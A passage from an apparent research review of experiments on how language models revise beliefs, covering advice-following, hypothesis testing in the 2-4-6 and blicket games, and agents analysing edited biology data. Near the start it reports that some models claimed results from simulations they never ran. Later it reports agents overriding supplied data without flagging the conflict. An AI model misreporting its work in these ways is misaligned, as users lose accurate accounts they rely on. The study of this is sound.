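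In a harder version, no formula gives the answer and the model has to approximate it by simulation. Models recognised the need for simulation without a hint. But when they couldn't run code, they proceeded as if they could, and some reported results from simulations they had never run. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

This is strong evidence against the idea that language models can't revise beliefs properly, and it agrees with DERELAB's result for Qwen3-32B. A test that makes a model answer at once can miss an ability the model has when it can work through the problem first.

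Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models' probabilities were consistent with one another, for example whether the chances of rival outcomes added up to 100%. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, the answers were usually inconsistent. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent answers in three of 30 scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one. An agent that starts a new conversation for each part of a task may therefore hold inconsistent beliefs, even if it reasons soundly within each one.

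### When the model must judge the evidence itself

ProteinWorld supplies information that an agent usually lacks, namely how much more likely a piece of evidence is if a given hypothesis is true. An agent reading a log isn't told that an entry is eight times more likely if the payment system is at fault. It has to consider the payment system as a possible cause, notice the entry and estimate how much it matters, and an expectation could distort any of these steps.

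Suppose the agent explains away part of the entry and treats it as only twice as likely under a payment fault as under a database fault. Its confidence in a database fault then falls from 80% to 67%, instead of to 33%. The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly but still rates a database fault as more likely, and a model could make this mistake while passing every ProteinWorld test.

Filbry and colleagues' other test, a game of 20 Questions about animals, comes closer to this situation because the model itself estimates how likely each answer would be for each animal. Reasoning helped here too, but less, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Even a perfect score would show only that a model had combined its own estimates correctly. A model that wrongly thought penguins can't swim could reason correctly from that belief and rule out penguins on learning that the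 animal swims.

Two studies from October 2026 asked models to judge realistic evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models read up to 16 pieces of real scientific evidence about a hypothesis. Measured in log-odds, the evidence moved some models about three times as far as others. Starting from 50% confidence in the truth, the average shift would bring Qwen3 without reasoning to about 73% and Claude Opus 5, which moved least, to about 58%.

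The researchers have no agreed likelihood ratio for this evidence, so nobody can conclude from these figures alone that Opus 5 was too stubborn. It might have underrated good evidence, or it might have known the field well enough that the evidence added little. But the models can't all have given the evidence the right weight unless they differed in what they already knew.

In the other study, *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), models estimated the risk that a patient would need a ventilator, then read that the patient had got better or worse. Bad news moved their estimates more than matching good news did. The difference averaged about 5 percentage points when the evidence was subtle and 20 points when it was strong.

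Part of such a difference can come from the scale, since a risk of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. The researchers corrected for this, and the difference remained for moderate and strong evidence. It isn't necessarily an error, because a sharp drop in a patient's oxygen level may tell a doctor more than an equal rise. It also doesn't look like clinging to a first impression, since it depended on whether the news was good or bad. A cautious doctor might want the models to give bad news more weight when deciding on treatment, but an estimate of risk should not have that caution built in.

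### Giving way too easily

An agent can also abandon a sound belief because something contradicts it. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, tested about 30 models and found that those good at revising often did worse on problems where no revision was needed. In DERELAB, one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed both faults. It revised correctly after only 26% of contrary facts on inheritance problems, and it wrongly changed its answer after 36% of irrelevant facts on the easier problems with branching hierarchies.

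Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, designed an experiment that separates clinging from giving way. Most of the researchers work at Google. A model first answers a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of the town of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each. The model then sees the question again, with two things varied:

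- Its first answer is either visible or replaced by "xx".
- Another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, agrees with the first answer, disagrees or gives no opinion. This adviser doesn't exist, and the researchers simply chose what it would say.

The experiment would not work on people, because they remember what they answered. A language model's only record of its answer is in its context, so the researchers can remove that record by hiding the answer.

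When there is no advice, the model has learned nothing new, so any extra confidence when its answer is visible must come from seeing the answer. When the answer is hidden, the model has nothing to cling to, and its response to the advice can be compared with Bayes' rule. The table shows how far the final confidence of the main model, Gemma 3 12B, in its first answer was above or below the correct level:

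| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | +0.210 |
| Agrees | +0.051 | +0.090 |
| Disagrees | −0.300 | +0.086 |

With no advice and no visible answer, the model's confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy. When the model could see its own answer, it was overconfident by 21 points and never changed it. When the answer was hidden, opposing advice made the model underconfident by 30 points. When the model saw both its answer and opposing advice, its confidence was off by only about 9 points because the two errors partly cancelled out. An experiment that always left the answer visible, as an ordinary chat does, would have made the model look fairly well calibrated and hidden both errors.

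When advice disagreed with the model's initial answer, the model changed its answer 85% of the time if the initial answer was hidden from it and 39% if it was visible. With the answer hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, while agreeing advice moved it by close to the right amount.

Bayes' rule also says when the model should switch. If it has confidence p in its answer and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees, then

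odds that the first answer is right = p/(1 − p) × (1 − a)/a

These odds fall below 1 only if p is less than a, so the model should switch only when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With its answer hidden, the model switched more often than not at any confidence below 77% when the adviser's accuracy was 50%, below 92% when it was 60%, and below 96% when it was 70%. According to the prompt, 50% accuracy was no better than chance, so the 50% adviser should never have led the model to switch.

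If a model is 75% confident in its first answer and an adviser who is 60% accurate disagrees, the odds that the answer is right fall from 3:1 to 2:1. The first answer is still more likely to be right, so a model that switches will be wrong two times out of three.

Kumaran and colleagues then tested why the model was less likely to change its answer when it could see it. The effect persisted when the prompt contained all the facts needed to answer, so the model was not just favouring the prompt over its memory. But the effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size. The model then changed its answer about 33% of the time when it saw that answer and 31% when it didn't. Ordinary anchoring would not depend on whose answer it was. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, a study of 19 models, also found that models may judge options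 in ways that favour their own earlier choices.

Models may be oversensitive to opposing advice because training has taught them to defer. Developers often train them on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward agreement with the user. Kumaran and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, because a model that simply deferred should also give too much weight to advice that agrees with its answer.

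Both effects appeared in Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o. The reasoning model o1-preview also stuck to its visible answers, but the researchers couldn't access the probabilities needed to check whether it overreacted to advice. All these models are old, and current ones may not have the same weaknesses to the same degree.

How researchers measure confidence may affect such results. Kumaran and colleagues used the probabilities that the model assigned to its possible answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) later found that these probabilities follow how likely an answer is to be correct, whereas the confidence a model states in words reflects how ready it is to commit to the answer. A researcher who only asks an agent how sure it is may mistake its readiness to commit to an answer for evidence that the answer is correct.

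The Google experiment may help explain why DERELAB's models gave too little weight to contrary facts while Gemma gave too much to contrary advice. DERELAB runs as a continuous chat, so a model's earlier "yes" remains in view, and the contrary evidence is presented as a plain fact rather than as advice. Researchers could check this explanation by hiding the earlier answers or attributing them to another model. If the gap shrank, the models had been favoring their own answers; otherwise, the problem would be how they handle exceptions.

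A scaffold could easily make the same change for an agent by removing an early diagnosis from the context, but the Google results suggest that this could backfire when a second model reviews the agent's work. Gemma responded almost correctly to opposing advice when it could see its own answer, but was badly underconfident when it couldn't.

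## Experiments in which the model chooses the tests

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the evidence a model would read. An agent usually decides which logs to open, so it can hold on to an expected scenario by never looking for anything that would contradict it. It can weigh each result correctly and still be wrong, because every result it reads fits its guess. Psychologists have studied this kind of search in people since 1960, and researchers have adapted two of their games for language models.

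### The 2-4-6 game

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule relating three numbers. To find the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

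One 19-year-old student began like this:

| Numbers | Her reason | Fits the hidden rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Two added each time | Yes |
| 14, 16, 18 | Even numbers in order of magnitude | Yes |
| 20, 22, 24 | Same reason | Yes |
| 1, 3, 5 | Two added to preceding number | Yes |

She announced that the rule was to keep adding two, which was wrong. She could have discovered the mistake by testing 2, 6, 10, which fits the hidden rule but not hers. She tried it only after hearing she was wrong, and then announced three more rules about equal steps. She then tried 1, 4, 9 and found the answer, 17 minutes after starting. Another student also began with ideas about even numbers, but tried sets such as 6, 4, 2 and 1, 17, 23 before announcing anything. She got the rule right the first time, in nine minutes.

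Six of the 29 students were right at their first announcement, 22 were wrong and one never announced a rule. Wason counted how often the students' sets were incompatible with the reasons they had given, and divided that by how often the sets were compatible. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six who were right and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. Fifteen of the 22 had tried no incompatible sets. The six also tried more sets before announcing a rule, eight on average against fewer than four, so they had more evidence of every kind.

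Students didn't always drop a rule after learning it was wrong. In 16 of 31 cases, the next set they tried still fitted the rule they had just announced. Three students later announced the same rule again in different words.

### Why testing positive cases is often sensible

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected to calling this behaviour a confirmation bias. They described it as a positive test strategy, in which people examine cases that should fit if their guess is right. A negative test examines a case that should not fit. Either kind can refute a guess, depending on how the guess relates to the truth. Suppose a player guesses "add two each time":

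| Hidden rule | Positive tests | Negative tests |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | Can never refute the guess | 2, 4, 7 fits, which refutes it |
| Three even numbers | 1, 3, 5 doesn't fit, which refutes it | 4, 6, 2 fits, which refutes it |
| Consecutive even numbers, increasing | 1, 3, 5 doesn't fit, which refutes it | Can never refute the guess |

Wason had deliberately chosen a rule broader than the ones most people guess, so only negative tests could expose their mistakes. Outside the laboratory, Klayman and Ha argued, people more often want to explain something uncommon, with a guess that covers about the right number of cases. Under those conditions positive tests are more likely to refute a wrong guess:

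chance that a positive test refutes the guess / chance that a negative test does = (1 − p) / p

Here p is the share of all cases in which the thing happens. Suppose 100 of 1,000 payments on a website fail, and an agent guesses that the failures are the payments made with one bank's cards. Customers made 100 payments with those cards, and 60 failed. If the agent checks one of these 100 payments, which is the positive test, it has a 40% chance of finding one that went through, which would refute the guess. The other 900 payments include 40 failures, so checking one of the 900 has a 4.4% chance of refuting it. The positive test is nine times as likely to refute the guess, as the formula gives for p = 0.1.

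The strategy fails when the guess is too narrow. Suppose the real fault blocks every foreign card, and the bank is one of several foreign ones. All 30 payments made with its cards failed, and so did 70 made with other banks' cards. The agent can check all 30 without finding an exception, and will then report a problem at the bank. It would do better to check which bank issued the card for each failed payment, because 70 of the 100 would contradict its guess. Klayman and Ha count this as a positive test too, since it examines cases where the failure occurred. In the 2-4-6 game, the player can't start from known cases like this, except for the one example given at the start.

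### The game with language models

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice, once with reasoning and once without. Each model played 80 test games. The games used four groups of four rules, with five starting triples per group, and each triple fitted all four rules in its group. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits "all prime numbers", "non-increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime", and each of these was the hidden rule in one of the four games that started with that triple.

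A game had up to 45 turns. On each turn the model stated its current guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fitted. It never learned whether the guess was right. The software removed the model's reasoning after each turn, leaving only its guesses, its triples and the answers. The researchers counted a game as a success if the model named the rule at any point, even if it later changed its mind. They also computed a ratio:

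ratio = triples that contradict the model's latest guess / triples that fit it

The researchers added up both counts across all 80 games before dividing, and stopped counting in each game once the model had named the rule. A second model turned each guess into a short program that checked whether the triple fitted. One of the researchers checked 200 of these verdicts by hand and found that 197 were right.

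| Model | Reasoning | Success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 11% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 21% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 6% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 23% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 33% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 41% | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | Yes | 35% | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 50% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 73% | 0.66 |

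These figures come from games with the ordinary instructions. The paper's upper figure of 78% is Gemini's success rate with an added remedy.

Every model proposed more triples that fitted its guess than triples that contradicted it. GPT-4o found the rule in nine games, always with its first guess, before it had tested any triples. In the other 71 games, it proposed about 3,200 triples in total and never found the rule.

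Reasoning helped all three Qwen3 models solve more games, but their ratios fell. Qwen3-32B, for example, tested against its guesses much less often. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the gain did not come from reduced confirmation bias. The models may instead have thought of better guesses or drawn better conclusions from the answers. The ratio may also overstate how often models that don't reason deliberately challenge their guesses. Such a model produces its triple in a few tokens and may contradict its guess by accident, which counts the same as a deliberate challenge.

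Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, both among models with reasoning and among those without. But for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with reasoning, the ratio was lower in the games they solved than in those they didn't.

Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's objection and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. Some are, such as "at least one odd", which seven in eight triples satisfy. But fewer than one in 10,000 triples in the game's range satisfy "all cube numbers". Most wrong guesses will be broader than a rule that narrow, so positive tests can expose them, and a low ratio in those games is poor evidence of bias.

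### Comparing the ratios of people and models

GPT-4o's ratio of 0.25 and the 0.24 of the students who announced a wrong rule measure different things, although they are almost equal. Wason compared each reason with the triple it was given for and with every later triple, while Jhaveri and colleagues compared each triple only with the guess just before it.

The 19-year-old's first four sets show how much this matters. Wason's method gives ten comparisons. Two are incompatible because 1, 3, 5 contradicts the "even numbers" reason she had given twice, so her ratio is 2/8, or 0.25. If we compare each set only with the reason she gave for it, all four are compatible and her ratio is zero.

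The ratios are also averaged differently. Wason calculated a ratio for each student up to the first announcement and then took the mean. Each model's ratio pools the triples from all its games, so long, unsolved games dominate it. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning, about 86% of the triples come from games it never solved.

Success rates are also hard to compare. Of the 29 students, 21 eventually found the rule, but many were helped by hearing that an earlier announcement was wrong. The models never got that help, though they could guess again on every turn without being confident in the guess. The ratios are useful for comparing models under the same rules, or for comparing prompts, but they can't show whether a model is more or less biased than a person.

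### Remedies borrowed from psychology

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two prompts based on methods that had helped people. In Think-in-Opposites, they told the model to pick a feature of the last example, imagine a triple with the opposite feature and test whether it still fits the rule. In Dual-Goal, they called triples that fit the rule DAX and all others MED, and asked the model to find a rule for each.

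| Models | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The headline improvement, from 42% to 56%, is an average over the two remedies and covers only the models with reasoning, whose ratios also rose. Dual-Goal made the models without reasoning worse, perhaps because keeping track of two rules is hard for a model that can't work anything out before answering.

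Dual-Goal helped all six reasoning models most with rules about positive and negative numbers. Gemini's success on these rose from 40% to 93%. If a game starts with 97, 67, 37 and the rule is "all positive", a model has to test a negative number, and asking what a MED triple looks like may suggest that test. But Gemini's success on rules about odd and even numbers fell from 87% to 53%, so the prompt did not improve its testing in general.

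The human version of Dual-Goal also casts doubt on the ratio as an explanation. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 experiment by the psychologist Ryan Tweney and colleagues in which the DAX and MED labels greatly improved people's success, although people used even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two separate guesses and ran positive tests of both.

To separate testing from thinking of the right rule, Jhaveri and colleagues also gave the three Qwen3 models, with reasoning, a list of possible rules and said that all were equally likely. The models had only five guesses and four tests, but named the right rule in 69% to 79% of games. (Five different random guesses from a list of 12 would include the right rule 42% of the time.) Adding Think-in-Opposites more than doubled Qwen3-14B's ratio, from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79%. So some of the difficulty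 in the main experiment was probably in thinking of the rule, which more negative testing would only partly fix.

The researchers then tried to train models to behave this way without the prompt. They recorded the tests and reasoning that models produced under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, trained models to imitate them without it, and tested the trained models on new rules. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 41% to 64%. Qwen3-8B's rose from 21% to 35% when it learned from its own output, a gain that could be chance (p = .053), and to 59% when it learned from the larger model's. Part of the gain to 59% came from imitating a stronger model, since training on the larger model's ordinary output, produced without the prompt, raised Qwen3-8B's success rate to 44%.

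The training carried over to some other tasks. On mathematics problems where the models were told when an answer was wrong and could retry up to five times, the trained Qwen3-8B solved 60% of one competition set, up from 33% before training. The gains for Qwen3-32B were small enough to be due to chance. These problems test whether a model will abandon an answer after someone has rejected it, which is easier than finding an error without being told. The researchers didn't run the mathematics test on models trained with ordinary output, so the gains might have come from further training of any kind.

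### Finding what switches on a machine

Developmental psychologists use a different game to study how children learn about causes. The player has to work out which objects, called blickets, switch on a machine. Any one blicket is enough under an OR rule, while an AND rule requires all the blickets to be on the machine together.

GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned this into a text game for agents. An agent could put one object on the machine or take one off at each step, for up to 32 steps, and then had to say which objects were blickets. With eight objects there are 512 combinations of blickets and rule to consider. The researchers measured how much an agent learned from a step by how many of these it ruled out:

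information gain = log₂(possibilities before / possibilities after)

A step that halves the possibilities gains one bit of information. A simple program that always chose the most informative step solved every game and needed about as many steps for AND as for OR. The language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse with AND than with OR. Some models sometimes ruled out possibilities more slowly than an agent moving at random.

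The researchers then gave the models the program's record of well-chosen steps, which separates errors in choosing tests from errors in interpreting results. All the models did better on AND rules, so their choice of tests had been part of the problem. But only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score, and the others still misread some of the evidence even though they had all they needed.

GX-Chen and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment on people. The player first sees evidence that the machine follows an AND rule, and then gets new objects. Object A does nothing alone, but A and C together switch the machine on. Both are blickets if the rule is still AND, but only C is if the rule is OR. Four-year-olds tended to carry the AND rule over, while adults and most of the models answered as if the rule were OR. This may reflect a reasonable prior, since one cause is often enough to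 produce an effect, but these adults and models gave too little weight to the earlier evidence from the same machine.

The models also explored less under OR rules than under AND rules, whereas the children in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) explored about the same amount under both. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' bias, but the models could just as well have stopped exploring once the answer seemed clear, as adults also do.

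*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, gives a fairer comparison because people and models both chose their own tests. Each game used four objects and counted as solved only if the player identified both the blickets and the rule.

| Player | AND games solved | OR games solved |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
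| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. Samiei and colleagues write that even strong models generally stayed below the top human players, but they defined top players as those with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them. The models' results are also less certain than they would be with 24 different games, because each model played the same six arrangements of blickets four times, at a setting that minimises random variation.

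The adults' weakness with AND rules depended partly on who chose the tests. Adults who chose their own tests identified the right objects in 69% of AND games, compared with 45% for those who watched someone else's tests. A third group, who proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, succeeded in only 12%. The earlier comparison of models with adults and children used people who had only watched, so it probably understates what adults can do.

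Scaffolds can help models search for the rule. GX-Chen and colleagues had a model write many possible rules as short programs, treat them as equally likely and choose steps that would rule out the most. The scaffold ran the programs and deleted any that a result contradicted. With enough rules on the list, the performance gap between AND and OR rules disappeared. The method suits a game in which one result can eliminate a rule for certain, but a line in a real log seldom eliminates an explanation for certain.

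*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the machine's rule changes partway through, so an agent that stops testing a confirmed rule will miss the change. Their scaffold, built at the company Amigo AI, ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 through fixed stages of exploring, combining objects, evaluating and verifying. When a smaller model detected that a rule had stopped working, the scaffold alerted the agent that the rule appeared to have changed and told it to investigate. Alderete and colleagues credit this alert with preventing premature commitment, but the fixed stages accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy. The people who wrote the alert also knew that the rule would change. The scaffold had similar alerts for machines that responded to the order of the objects or worked only some of the time, but it brought no reliable benefit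 on either kind.

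## Experiments that alter an agent's data

In the games with triples and blickets, a model could not know the rule in advance. But agents doing real tasks often know a lot about their subject from training, so they may expect a particular answer before they see the data. If that answer is correct, it doesn't show whether the agent found it in the data or remembered it. Researchers can find out by changing the data and running the agent again.

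### Three edits to each file

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with questions from BAISBench. Luo, Jia and colleagues (2025), who introduced that test in *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery*, drew its 193 multiple-choice questions from 41 published studies. Each question comes with data on how active each gene was in thousands of individual cells. Zhang and Li found 22 questions that a single calculation on the data could settle, and dropped four of them because the data did not support the official answer. They edited the data for the other 18 in three ways:

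- *Evidence preserved.* They shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the cells and donors, which doesn't affect the answer.
- *Evidence withdrawn.* They removed what an agent needs to answer, for example by deleting a gene or taking the healthy people out of a comparison with patients.
- *Evidence reversed.* They made a different option correct, for example by swapping the values of two genes.

Zhang and Li chose the deciding calculation for each question in advance and repeated it on every edited file. It had to give the original answer when they preserved the evidence, no answer when they withdrew it, and a specified new answer when they reversed it. During development, one agent detected a swap from a file name left inside a compressed file. To hide their edits from the agents, Zhang and Li then passed every file, including the originals, through the same program, which also removed stored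 summaries of the unedited data.

Each agent started afresh on each version, with the same prompt and no web access. Zhang and Li then calculated:

evidence-grounded accuracy = share of cases in which (the original answer is correct) and (with evidence withdrawn, the answer changes or the agent says the data can't support one) and (with evidence reversed, the agent gives the new answer)

An agent that recalled every answer and ignored the files would score 100% for ordinary accuracy and zero on this measure.

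### The missing gene

One question is which of four genes "was used to identify endothelial cells", the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The correct answer, PECAM1, is the gene whose average activity in endothelial cells exceeds its average in all other cells by the most. Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence by deleting PECAM1 from the data and reversed it by swapping PECAM1's values with those of PAX7.

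After the deletion, Claude Opus 5.5 reported that PECAM1 was not in the dataset's gene list, then chose it as "the only option left". Zhang and Li call this noticing without acting. All 16 runs on this question were correct with the original data, and all 16 still chose PECAM1 after the deletion:

| Agent | Runs | Said the data couldn't support an answer after the deletion | Answer after the swap |
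|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | Yes | PAX7 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 2 | No | PAX7 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1 | No | PECAM1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | No | PECAM1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | No | PECAM1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3 | No | PECAM1 |
| Biomni | 1 | No | PECAM1 |

Only Haiku's three runs meet every condition, so evidence-grounded accuracy on this question is 3/16, or 19%. The benchmark's own scoring still uses the original answer, so it gives full marks to the 11 runs that kept PECAM1 after the swap and none to the five that followed the data.

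Choosing PECAM1 after the deletion may have been reasonable, because the agent had to pick one of four genes and the other three are known markers of other kinds of cell. Zhang and Li tested how much the forced choice mattered by letting the agents answer that the data were insufficient. The Claude agents never gave this answer with the original data, but gave it in 57% of runs with the evidence withdrawn. Allowing it reduced the credit they earned for the original answer in the runs with the evidence withdrawn from 77% to 31%. Much of the agents' failure to act on what they noticed therefore came from the answer format, though they still often gave the original answer when they could have declined.

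### Results for six agents

Zhang and Li ran three Claude models in the Claude Code scaffold, two GPT models in Codex CLI, and Sonnet 5 again in Biomni, a scaffold built for biology. Each agent ran three times on each version of a question, except Biomni, which ran once.

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
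| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

The three Claude Code agents averaged 95% with the data, 83% without it and 41% on evidence-grounded accuracy. Random variation doesn't explain the changes in their answers, because the agents gave the same answer 98% of the time both when Zhang and Li preserved the evidence and when they reran the original.

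The 83% is probably unusually high for this benchmark. *HeurekaBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5, an older model, answered 53% of BAISBench questions without data. Questions that one simple calculation can settle may also have the most familiar answers.

Haiku was the least accurate agent but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from switching to another option after the evidence was removed, without saying that anything was missing. The formula counts any change of answer as a response, although the new guess is no better supported than the old one. Under a stricter version, which requires the agent to say that the data can't support an answer, all six agents scored between 17% and 28%.

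The other 59% of cases do not measure how often the Claude agents locked on, because some of those answers were wrong to begin with and others failed only the withdrawal test, in which an agent receives no contrary evidence. The reversed data test locking on more directly. On those data, the Claude agents followed the new evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. These rates are imprecise because there were only 18 questions. Opus's 59%, for example, has a 95% interval of 39% to 80%.

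### Hiding the gene names

The agents might have kept their original answers because they couldn't analyse the data well enough to see the change. To test this, Zhang and Li replaced each gene's name with a meaningless code in ten questions about genes and in the data. They kept the measurements and the edits the same, and the calculation that determines the answer still gave the same gene.

| Claude agents on ten gene questions | Names shown | Names hidden |
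|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The agents were almost as accurate with the gene names hidden, so they could do the analysis. When they could no longer recognise the genes, they followed the reversed evidence far more often. The rate rose from 53% to 93% for GPT-5.6-Sol and from 53% to 87% for GPT-5.6-Terra. The expectation therefore came largely from what the models had learned about those genes in training. Deleting an agent's early guesses from its context would not remove such an expectation.

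One comparison suggests that prior knowledge isn't what stops agents from following reversed evidence. Across all 18 questions, the Claude agents followed it in 62% of runs where they had answered correctly without data and 57% of the rest. If prior knowledge were the obstacle, the first figure should be lower. But hiding the names is a better test, because it changes the same questions, while these two groups contain different ones. Hiding a name may still do more than remove an expected answer, because the name can also help an agent judge whether the measurements are plausible.

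*Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) used the same method on a task without a single right answer. Claude ranked the 20 best drug targets among 100 genes for each of four cancers, with instructions to use only the data supplied. Replacing the gene names with codes changed 16% of the choices. In colorectal cancer, the gene KRAS ranked fifth under a code and first under its own name, and Claude justified the higher rank by citing existing drugs that were not in the data. The named and coded lists shared 90% of their genes for a leukaemia with strong signals in the data, but 75% for a brain cancer with weak ones. Under Bayes' rule, prior knowledge should count for more when the data are weak, but using it here broke the instructions.

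### Four problems with invented data

Zhang and Li also used four statistical genetics problems from the GeneBench-Pro benchmark. The problems' datasets are synthetic, so a model could have memorized little about the specific answers. Each edit to the data changes the correct answer in an exactly known way. In one problem, agents estimate how much stronger a DNA loop is in one group of samples than in another, so swapping the groups should reverse the sign of the estimate.

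The agents found these problems much harder. Opus 5.5 passed 42% of its runs on the original data, Sonnet 5 passed 17% and Haiku 4.5 passed none. With the data reversed, their pass rates were 25%, 8% and zero. A run passes only if every number is close enough to the true one, so an agent can fail on both versions of the data and still have responded correctly to the edit. On the DNA problem, for example, Opus gave 1.87 before the exchange and −1.87 after it. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40.

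Zhang and Li therefore also checked whether each agent's second answer was the right transformation of its own first answer. The Claude models' second answer was the right transformation in 53% of runs, about the same as the 47% agreement between their repeated runs on unchanged data. Both figures were 50% for GPT-5.6-Sol, and Biomni's second answer was the right transformation on two of the four problems. The agents' main problem here seems to have been unreliable analysis, with no sign that they clung to an expected result, but four problems are too few to be sure.

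Agents often failed to notice that evidence had been removed when no data were visibly missing. The Claude agents flagged the problem in 78% of runs when Zhang and Li removed one group of samples, but never when the researchers shuffled the genetic data or the measured traits so that the two no longer matched. In the shuffled runs, the agents fitted a model and reported no effect. This was a fair description of the shuffled data, but the agents did not warn that something had destroyed the signal.

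### When distrusting the data is reasonable

An agent that keeps its answer may be reasoning well, because a file that contradicts textbook biology is more likely to contain an error than to overturn the textbook. In one reversed dataset, Zhang and Li moved the activity of RHO, a gene characteristic of rod cells in the eye, to cone cells. Sonnet 5 found RHO highest in cones, decided that the column looked mislabelled and answered "rods" from known biology. It was correct that the file had a problem. If one file in 100 has such an error, one such textbook fact in 10,000 is false, and either would produce the same measurements, then the error is 100 times more likely to be the explanation.

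Zhang and Li reply that their measure concerns the data supplied in the run and doesn't penalise prior knowledge in itself. They accept that distrusting surprising data can be good practice, but add that in most runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often than reversals overall (67% against 61%).

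This reply is a valid criticism of the benchmark, because a score meant to show that an agent can analyse data should not stay high when the agent ignores the data. Failing to mention the conflict is also a fault, since a user needs to know when an agent has overruled a measurement. The agents were not completely silent, however, as only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer after a reversal claimed that the data fully supported it.

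The reply is less convincing on whether the agents were wrong to keep their answers, because the questions are not clearly about the supplied data alone. Luo and colleagues designed the benchmark to test whether agents can recover established conclusions, and one of their sample questions calls for external knowledge. The tendon question asks which gene "was used", and no edit to a file can change what researchers did in the original study. Hiding the names doesn't settle the matter either, because an agent has no reason to distrust measurements of a gene it can't identify, and so a careful reasoner would also follow the data more often. The experiment shows where the agents' expectation came from, but not that they gave it too much weight, so an unknown part of the 30% may have been justified.

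The ordinary-looking reversals are better evidence of a fault, because textbook biology gives an agent little reason to doubt them, although the agent might still remember what the published study found. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test with medical images, which replaced the image in 40 diagnostic questions with one that fitted a different answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. A patient with a different disease contradicts no established fact, so the model had less reason to distrust the data. But the new images may have been harder to read, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

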